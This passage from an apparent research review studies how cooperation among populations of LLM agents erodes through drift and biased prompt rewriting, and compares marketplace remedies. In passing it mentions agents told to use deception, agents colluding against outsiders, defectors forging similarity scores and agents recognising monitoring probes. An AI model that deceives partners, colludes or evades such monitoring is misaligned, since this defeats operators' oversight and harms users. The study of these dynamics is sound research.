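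In another version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Claude populations became even richer, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and lost heavily. Because Claude agents punished so rarely, an agent that never punished would have earned almost the same as the rest, and its strategy could have spread by drift.

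Ten generations leave little time for naive cooperators to erode conditional cooperation. The population turned over about four and a half times in each run. In a population of 12, a naive strategy that succeeds in drifting past the invasion threshold x* takes about five turnovers to get there, and defectors would then still have to arrive and spread.

### Selection or biased rewriting?

In most evolutionary models, mutation produces a new strategy at random. A language model that rewrites a strategy may instead change it in a consistent direction. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. They could not rule out that this bias caused some of the change.

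Biased rewriting could erode conditional cooperation much faster than drift. If each turnover converted 1% of tit-for-tat (TFT) agents into naive cooperators and never the reverse, naive cooperators would pass an x* of 63% after about 100 turnovers, whatever the population size. Among 1,000 agents, drift takes about 420 turnovers to reach that share in the cases where it does.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control that can detect this kind of bias. Its 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic problems instead of playing a cooperation game, and differed only in their system prompts. In one market, agents lost money for wrong answers. In another, they paid for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, and each new agent's prompt was a rewritten version of a profitable agent's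 prompt. The control had no payments or bankruptcies. Two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round, and the prompts for their replacements came from randomly chosen members of the population.

In the control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. This suggests that rewriting favoured more thorough agents, although with ten runs the change could be due to chance. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though that market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Agents that wrote less saved money but got more sums wrong.

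The ability to retaliate could disappear in the same way, because an agent has to use tokens to check what its partner delivered. Selection for agents that use fewer tokens would then remove conditional cooperators without anyone choosing naivety. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents how the market paid them, so the collapse didn't require the agents to act strategically. The collapse was also quick, and in eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

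### Whole strategies for the prisoner's dilemma

In their 2025 experiment, Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 strategies in each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Populations of 12 agents then evolved by the Moran process. Each agent had one of these attitudes and drew a random strategy of that attitude for each 1,000-round match. The payoffs were the usual ones, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points. There was no mutation, and a run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude.

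Two studies repeated the experiment with newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alongside GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ChatGPT-4o had turned every strategy into code in the original experiment, but in this study each developer's own model did so, and the results therefore mixed coding ability with strategic preference. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) avoided this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies of four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

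The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. Each range covers all the models and three styles of prompt. If attitudes made no difference to earnings, the aggressive attitude would take over 33% of the time from an equal start and 67% of the time when eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive.

| Starting population | Errors | 2025 models | Newer Western models | Chinese models |
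|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | None | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Equal thirds | 10% of moves | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Eight of 12 aggressive | None | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Eight of 12 aggressive | 10% of moves | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Without errors, aggressive agents did worse than chance from an equal start in every case. Errors helped them because a partner's defection could then be an accident. With one style of prompt and no errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies earned 2.18 points per round against cooperative ones, while cooperative strategies earned 2.86 against each other. With errors, these scores fell to 2.02 and 2.05, so an aggressive newcomer had almost no disadvantage and could spread by luck.

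The cooperative and neutral attitudes come closest to the drifting pair in the theory. They cooperated with each other almost all the time and usually earned nearly the same, so chance often decided which of them won. With the default prompt, Kimi's cooperative and neutral attitudes each took over in 49% of runs. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model convert a tenth of the strategies again, the most frequent winner changed in five of 12 cases, each time from cooperative to neutral or the reverse.

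This drift was harmless because neither attitude was naive. This is clearest for Qwen3-Max, whose strategies for the default prompt behaved almost exactly like textbook ones. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated. Against them, its cooperative strategies cooperated in one round out of 1,000 and averaged 0.999 points, while the aggressive strategies averaged 1.004. A match between ALLD and either TFT or grim trigger would produce exactly these scores. The neutral strategies behaved the same way as the cooperative ones, so a population could drift between them without becoming easier to exploit.

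The design would also have hidden erosion if naive strategies had been present. Agents passed on an attitude, not a particular strategy, so a lenient strategy couldn't become more common within its set. Each run also stopped when one attitude had taken over, before a defector could appear and play against the winners. Payne and Alloui-Cros added a new agent in each phase of one tournament, but it moved at random, and none of their ten classic strategies was ALLC (always cooperate).

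### Hundreds of agents in anonymous groups

Pairs of agents can retaliate against each other, but many shared resources have hundreds of anonymous users. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of AI assistants that share access to an online service and slow it down for everyone if too many use it heavily. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and told it to be either Collective or Selfish. The models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games:

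- In the public goods game, a contribution costs one point, and the game doubles the pool before sharing it equally.
- In the collective-risk game, a player who doesn't contribute keeps a point, and everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. Restrained players take half as much as intensive ones. If everyone harvests intensively while the stock is full, nothing is left.

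Each game lasted 20 rounds and was played in random groups of 4 or 64. Agents could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. After every four games or so, each user compared earnings with another user and might adopt that user's model and attitude. With β = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, users copied only 73% of the time even when the other user's earnings were higher by the largest possible amount. Each user's model and attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which gave about two and a half mutations per generation across the population. Each run lasted 2,000 generations.

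The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

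The 23% welfare in the collective-risk game is no better a result than the 4% in the public goods game, because welfare in the collective-risk game is 24% even if all 64 players defect. Welfare falls below that when some players contribute but the group misses its target, because they lose their points for nothing. The worst possible result is to miss the target by one contribution. The evolved groups did slightly worse than if everyone had defected, as if about two players were contributing in vain each round.

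#### Why over-cooperation invited selfish agents

The collective-risk game requires only half the group to contribute, but Collective strategies contributed well over half the time. When Willis and colleagues tested them on every possible history of a seven-round game with four players, Gemini's strategies contributed 70% of the time, Claude's 79% and GPT's 91%.

If all 64 players contribute, each earns 2 points per round. A player that stops contributing earns 3, and the group still meets its target. Another 31 players can stop without causing harm. The remaining contributors could respond by contributing less, but most Collective strategies did not readily defect, so Selfish strategies had an immediate advantage.

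Players still score more on average by being selfish, even when groups begin to fail. A player's contribution earns them 2 points only if the group would otherwise have fallen one contribution short. If the other players decide independently, the chance of this is at most 4 in 9 in a group of four and about 1 in 10 in a group of 64. The expected return is therefore at most 0.89 points in the small group and 0.2 in the large one, less than the 1 point they give up to contribute.

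Large groups also fail more abruptly. Suppose Selfish agents never contribute and Collective agents always do. When the share of Selfish agents rises from 40% to 60%, the chance that a group of four meets its target falls from 82% to 52%. In a group of 64, it falls from 96% to 7%. Users would have little warning, because almost every large group would still succeed when 40% of agents were Selfish.

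Like naive cooperators, the Collective agents here keep contributing while others take advantage of them. The model writes that tolerance into their strategies from the beginning, so selfish agents can invade in a single step. In a TFT population, ALLC has to drift in first.

#### Why small groups did better

In the public goods game, a player gets back a share of its own contribution. For each point contributed, that share is 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the player's net loss nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97 points.

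Willis and colleagues think group selection also helped. Some groups of four consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and their members can earn so much that users copy them. When half the population is Collective, a Collective agent is in such a group one time in eight. In groups of 64, this practically never happens.

Lucky grouping can't be the whole explanation, though. If every agent ignored what the others did, a contributor in a group of four would always score half a point less than a free-rider with the same partners, so free-riders would do better on average. Contributing can raise an agent's score only if it leads others to contribute later. One player makes up a third of what each of the others sees in a group of four, but only 1/63 in a group of 64. Luck should also have mattered less when agents played 16 games per generation instead of 4, because good and bad draws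 would average out, yet the share of Collective users in small groups hardly changed.

The large groups made conditional cooperation difficult. Claude's most typical Collective strategy for the public goods game contributes in the first round, and then whenever at least half of the others contributed in the previous round. In a group of 64, 31 players could free-ride in every round without making the others stop contributing. The free-riders would earn about 2 points per round, and the contributors about 1.

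A stricter strategy, in which an agent contributes only after everyone else has, would cause a different problem. With a 1% error rate, at least one of the agent's 63 partners would fail to contribute by mistake in 47% of rounds, so cooperation would soon break down. In a pair, this would happen in only 1% of rounds. An agent in a large anonymous group therefore has to either tolerate free-riders or punish contributors along with them.

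#### How far the labels can be trusted

Good results don't always depend on a high share of Collective users. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with the Selfish attitude. Gemini's strategies preserved the stock in small groups whichever attitude the user chose. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, the Collective share fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. In groups of 64, welfare reached only 50% even when the whole group used Gemini's Collective strategies.

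Weaker selection slowed the move towards selfishness in large groups. The Collective share was 23% to 36% at β = 0.25, compared with 9% to 19% at β = 1. Welfare still stayed low, at 26% or less in every game. Willis and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, which would have a similar effect to weaker selection. They conclude that large groups need extra support such as reputation.

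These results seem to contradict those for the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperative attitudes usually won. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection method or the population size explains the difference. The 2026 results suggest that neither is needed to explain it, because cooperation did much worse in groups of 64 than in groups of 4, even though both populations had 512 users and the same copying rule. Whether and how strongly an agent's partners can respond to it probably matters more.

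### Agents that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave agents much more information about their partners. Each agent, running on the model Kimi K2, wrote a program that could read the opponent's program before playing ten rounds. Each agent then saw the other's code and the results, and could rewrite its own program. Each run repeated this process ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

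The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent collects one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which type would spread. In the Coin Game, score-maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

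Cooperative agents may have done better in the prisoner's dilemma because reciprocity is easy to program there. Their code became simpler over time, and many settled on variants of tit-for-tat (TFT). After the first round of programs, agents in both games used the opponent's code less and relied more on past play. Access to an opponent's code could in principle reveal a naive agent before anyone had tested it, as with PrudentBot, but these agents had little need to look for naive opponents.

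In a separate test in the same study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to read 239 strategies and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even with the strategies' names hidden. But naivety could still easily go unnoticed, because TFT and ALLC both cooperate with such a partner and even perfect predictions would not distinguish them.

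The evolutionary part of the study could not have shown neutral drift in any case, because it used the replicator equation.

### Networks in three languages

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) comes closer to the conditions for a cycle. A population of 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations, with strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. Successful prompts spread and mutated. Different kinds of network determined which agents played each other.

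Cooperation survived in every language and network, but it was much less steady in some than in others. It was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It swung between extremes in complete networks, where every agent is connected to every other, and in star networks, where one agent is at the centre. French populations were the most volatile, and Hindi populations drifted towards defection.

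The theory predicts repeated swings, and a complete network comes closest to its assumption of random matching. But other processes can cause swings too. In a star, for instance, one change in the central agent's prompt affects every game. To attribute the falls to naive cooperators, one would need to know that the agents' prompts had stopped making them retaliate before cooperation collapsed. The effect of language also suggests biased mutation, since the same model might rewrite a Hindi prompt differently from an English one. A control without selection, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, could test this.

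### What a direct test would need

The experiments differ in how new strategies arise and in whether an agent can respond to a particular defector.

| Experiment | Agents | New strategies | Target of retaliation | Competing types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 | Half the agents write new ones each generation | Individuals, through their records | Any strategy the model writes |
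| Willis and colleagues, 2025, and both extensions | 12 | None | The partner | Aggressive, cooperative, neutral |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 0.25% chance each for model and attitude | Only the whole group | Collective, Selfish |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Infinite | None during selection | The partner | Cooperative, deceptive, score-maximising |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | 50 | Mutated prompts | Neighbours in the network | Any strategy the prompts describe |

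Without mutation, defectors that have died out can't return once the remaining agents have become lenient. With as much rewriting as in the donor game, drift is hard to distinguish from the model's own bias. The 2026 experiment with 512 users had a moderate mutation rate and ran for roughly 1,000 turnovers, which is plenty of time for drift. But its agents couldn't single out defectors, so conditional cooperation gave them little protection that drift could erode.

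Researchers could test this directly, without waiting for drift. They could set up several populations with different shares of naive cooperators, add one defector to each, and see in which ones it starts to spread. Qwen3-Max's strategies already include retaliators and defectors, so they would only need to add an agent that always cooperates. With 12 agents, 1,000-round matches and no errors, the theory predicts that a lone defector will earn more than everyone else if at least five of the other 11 are naive. Replacing the naive agents with a second kind of retaliator should remove the effect.

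A second experiment could leave out defectors and measure whether agents lose the ability to retaliate as models rewrite their prompts. Researchers would have to test each new version against a defector from outside the population, because the agents' earnings and cooperation rates would look the same whether or not they could still retaliate. Running the experiment with and without a charge for tokens would show whether the charge makes agents lose this ability faster.

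## Which rules and institutions around the agents help?

Naive cooperators (ALLC) endanger a population only if they become common, defectors (ALLD) profit from meeting them, and cooperation is slow to return after a collapse. A marketplace's operator can make any of these conditions less likely by changing the rules, whatever strategies the agents use. Researchers have tested several such rules on language models, but mostly to see whether they produce cooperation, not whether it lasts.

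### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare rules while keeping the games and models the same. It uses four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 2.
- In the public goods game, three players share a pool that grows by half.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains 2 points and the dearer one loses 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other.
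- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a business decides whether to share the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every two-player and three-player game three times, except under the reputation rules, where partners changed each round. The table gives average scores, scaled so that 0 is the score if everyone defects and 1 is the score if everyone cooperates.

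| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Score with equal shares of each model | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again with 80% probability and see the last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change, and agents see their new partner's recent games | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, long record | As above, plus the games of the partner's former partners, and so on | 0.23 | Not tested |
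| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a public plan move for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the scores after models with higher payoffs had spread under the replicator equation. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, 90% to 100% of outcomes became cooperative. Models that mishandled a mechanism lost their users. For instance, GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator and scored 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85.

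Cooperation can therefore survive selection under these rules, but the replicator equation can't show whether it survives drift, and no new models entered the population. Several survivors also earned almost the same score. In the prisoner's dilemma with mediation, four of the six finished within 0.007 points of each other. In a finite market, users could drift among models like these, and we couldn't tell from the scores whether the model that spread was easier to exploit.

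### Contracts and mediators

A contract can protect an agent that never protects itself. Suppose that an agent that defects against a cooperator has to pay it 3 points in damages. With the payoffs used earlier, the game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Agent defects | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |

A naive cooperator now earns 3 whoever it meets, and a defector earns 1. Defectors can't invade even if every agent is naive, so the threshold x* no longer matters. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better move against both kinds of partner. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for games with any number of players, using a payment larger than the most a player could gain by changing its move.

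The same contract weakens the population's other defences. When a tit-for-tat (TFT) agent meets a defector, it collects damages once, then starts defecting too and earns 1 per round. At δ = 0.9 it averages 1.2, while a naive cooperator keeps cooperating, collects damages every round and averages 3. Selection therefore favours naive cooperators over TFT agents whenever defectors appear. This does no harm while someone enforces the contract, but if enforcement ended after 94% of agents had become naive, defectors could take over completely.

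A contract also has to cover everyone. In CoopEval, it took effect only if all the players accepted it. An agent that cooperates even with partners who refuse to sign can still be exploited, but it loses nothing as long as everyone signs, so its strategy could spread by drift. A marketplace could prevent this by requiring every user to accept the contract and leave a deposit before entering. Someone would still have to check what each agent delivered. If the operator did this for everyone, TFT agents would no longer lose points by checking on partners themselves, and naive agents would lose one of their advantages over them.

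Agents don't always draft good contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the models' proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. In the trust game, Claude's proposals did this 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%. Tewolde and colleagues also found that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" when playing under contracts. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely. Qwen3 averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player earns when all cooperate. Claude generally did better after selection had reduced the number of models that occasionally defected.

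A mediator, by contrast, retaliates on the agents' behalf. It cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but if only one delegates, it defects for that one. Two delegating agents earn 3 each, while a defector that stays outside earns 1 against a delegating agent. A naive cooperator that stays outside earns nothing, so it can't spread by drift in a population of delegating agents. An agent that always delegates doesn't need the ability to retaliate, so it has no such ability to lose if its prompt is edited.

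Such an agent can lose its judgement about mediators, because an agent that delegates to any mediator earns as much as a careful one while the mediator on offer is sound. Not all mediators are sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators that models proposed, and the figures were about 22% lower in the other two games. An operator could supply one well-tested mediator instead, but every user would then depend on it.

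### Why repetition weakens when partners change

With a fixed partner, a defector faces its victim again in the next round. If partners change, only strangers can respond, and they have to rely on the defector's record. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff was 1.77 with fixed partners, 1.41 with changing partners and short records, and 1.36 with changing partners and long records. The average would have been 2 under full cooperation and 1 under full defection.

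The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so a good record brought little reward. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so a few uncooperative agents could damage relations among all the others. In most interactions under these rules, the models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other agent's intentions.

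Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that long records may have buried the useful information, and that the agents had no shared norm for interpreting them. An official assessment rule could supply that norm. The paper stresses that the ranking applies only to these particular designs, and others might do better. Still, if an operator can keep pairs of agents together, doing so is simpler than asking strangers to judge each other.

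### Who meets whom

Matching can also protect cooperators if agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) simulated repeated games in which any finite automaton could appear as a mutant. With random matching, cooperation rose and fell repeatedly, and defection was considerably more common than cooperation, because indirect invasions kept removing cooperative strategies. With a small amount of assortment, conditional strategies sustained high levels of cooperation.

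A simple calculation shows how the two work together. Let r be the chance that an agent's partner has the same strategy as the agent itself, with random matching the rest of the time. In the donation game, a rare defector can then invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC once the share of naive cooperators exceeds

[(1 − c/b)/(1 − r) − (1 − δ)] / δ.

With r = 0 this is the usual x*. The table uses δ = 0.9 and a benefit of three times the cost.

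| Assortment, r | Naive share that lets defectors in | Can rare TFT agents spread among defectors? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | No |
| 0.05 | 67% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 71% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 81% | Yes |
| 1/3 | Defectors can't invade | Yes |

A little assortment mainly speeds up recovery. If TFT agents meet each other 5% of the time, they earn enough to outweigh their first-round losses to defectors, so they can spread without first becoming numerous by chance. Much more assortment is needed to stop ALLC agents from opening the way to defectors, since r, the level of assortment, must reach c/b. Below that level, these naive cooperators can still drift upwards, but they must become more common than they would without assortment before defectors can invade.

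An operator could create assortment by sorting agents, or let it arise by allowing them to leave their partners. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach with 100 simulated agents, again using automata. After any round, an agent could leave its partner for a new one it knew nothing about. Averaged over a wide range of game lengths and benefit-to-cost ratios, cooperation was 42% higher than when agents had to stay, and it was not lower for any combination tested.

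Leaving also helps defectors, because they can cheat a partner and leave before it retaliates. If everyone cooperated from the first round, an agent that did this with every partner would earn 4 points per round. Stable cooperation therefore has to begin with a probation period in which both partners defect. One strategy in the paper defects in the first round, then cooperates, and leaves if its partner defects after that. At δ = 0.8, a population using it earns 2.6 points per round instead of 3.

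This strategy has a naive version, which also defects once but then cooperates forever and never leaves. The two earn the same until a defector arrives. A defector that is free to move can find the naive agents more easily, because conditional agents soon abandon it while naive ones keep it as a partner. A rare defector does better than the residents once 11% of them are naive, by the same kind of calculation as for x*. If the conditional agents stayed and retaliated forever instead, the figure would be 58%.

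Yet defectors that get in this early are less likely to take over. Cooperating pairs stay together, so the agents looking for partners are increasingly defectors, who then mostly meet each other. Graser and colleagues show that defectors take over from fewer starting mixtures when conditional agents leave than when they retaliate, and that failed invasions remove more of the naive agents. These advantages require defectors to arrive while both kinds of cooperator are present. If mutations are so rare that the naive version has already replaced the conditional one, no remaining agent will leave a defector.

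The option to leave also gives a population another way out of defection. Among defectors, an agent that defects once and leaves earns the same as the others, so it can become common by drift. Once such agents are common, a newcomer that stays after the first round and then cooperates can invade, because any partner that also stays is probably like itself. Unlike the route through suspicious tit-for-tat, this works even if games are short. But Graser and colleagues prove that even with partner choice, no equilibrium is immune to indirect invasion, since agents can lose an unused readiness to leave just as they can lose one to retaliate.

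### Similarity signals between models

Agents that have never met might cooperate if they know that they tend to make the same decisions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to a partner, then had them play CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma once. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the increase in cooperation occurring by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a similarity score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at 100%.

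Many models treated the score as the chance that their partner would make the same move. If so, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gets the 4 points for exploiting it only if the partner doesn't also defect. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better once the chance of matching moves exceeds one third, the same level of assortment that protects naive cooperators. In Kundu and colleagues' game, the figure is one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject it for that reason.

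The signal works only if the score predicts how the partner will behave in the game, but some models cooperated even when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude still cooperated at high scores when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly identified these scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Models also overestimated their similarity to each other. Their answers to a set of very hard exam questions differed so much that they almost always defected when given agreement scores, yet after reading each other's reasoning on the same questions, they judged themselves similar enough to cooperate often.

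The protection would fail if defectors could fake the signal. Suppose agents meet only once and cooperate with any partner that shows a score of 80%. A defector with a forged score earns 4 from each of them, while they earn 3 from one another. It can therefore invade even before naive cooperators spread, because every agent that trusts the score acts as a naive cooperator towards it. In longer games, agents could limit the damage by using the score only to choose their first move and then retaliating against defection.

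Conditional cooperation can erode even when scores are accurate. An agent that ignores the scores and always cooperates earns the same as the others while all scores are high, so its strategy can spread by chance. Scores computed from ordinary trading wouldn't identify such an agent.

### Monitoring the naive share

An operator could try to measure erosion directly by estimating the share of agents that never retaliate and comparing it with x*. Its logs would help it estimate x*, since they show how long partnerships last and perhaps what each side gains. For example, if the benefit of cooperation were only twice its cost, x* at δ = 0.9 would be 44% instead of 63%. But if every agent in the market cooperates, the logs don't show which ones would retaliate.

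To find out, the operator needs probes, which are test agents that defect and record what happens next. A probe could cooperate for a few rounds, defect once, and see whether its partner still cooperates in the following round. If 50 out of 100 randomly chosen agents did, the true share would probably lie between 40% and 60%, just below the 63% threshold. With 400 probes, the margin of error would shrink to about five points. Agents that share a model and instructions will tend to respond alike, so testing each combination thoroughly and weighting the results by market share may take fewer probes.

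One defection is enough to measure average forgiveness, but it would misclassify tit-for-two-tats as naive, so probes should use several patterns of defection. Probes, like test defectors, should also look like ordinary partners.

When a probe exploits a naive cooperator once, the cooperator's user loses 3 points. The operator can refund this loss in full, which it couldn't do with permanent test defectors. If the operator can run copies of the agents outside the market, it can test them there without users losing any points. The best time to do this is before a new model release enters the market.

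The operator should set the alarm well below x*, and lower still if agents can leave their partners, as the 11% figure shows. The operator should also keep individual results private so that defectors can't use them. Monitoring only gives the operator time to respond to erosion by adding conditional cooperators, requiring contracts or asking a developer to restore a model's ability to retaliate.

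### Choosing among the remedies

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each set of rules, based on the documents AI companies release with their models. The card would list the mechanism's requirements, its guarantees and the failures testers have observed. He also proposes that evaluators check whom the cooperation harms, since agents that cooperate well with each other may collude against outsiders. The table compares the remedies in a similar way.

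| Remedy | Effect on erosion | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting partnerships | Make retaliation possible, but don't stop ALLC spreading | Partners that meet again | Fewer chances to find better partners | Retaliation disappears while nobody needs it |
| Contracts | Remove defectors' gain from ALLC | Proof of delivery and enforceable payments | Deposits and arbitration | Enforcement lapses after agents have become naive |
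| Mediators | Penalise ALLC agents that don't delegate | A trusted third party with a public plan | Users give up control of the move | Agents accept a badly designed mediator |
| Assortment | Raises x* and speeds recovery | A way to match similar agents | Less mixing between groups | Defectors pass as cooperators |
| Leaving partners | Makes takeover harder and recovery easier | A supply of new partners | A probation period with each partner | Defectors cheat and move on |
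| Similarity scores | Let agents refuse dissimilar strangers | Scores that predict behaviour in the game | Testing and verification | Forged or irrelevant scores |
| Monitoring | Gives warning before x* | Disguised probes or copies of the agents | Test runs and refunds | Agents recognise the probes, or nobody acts on the results |
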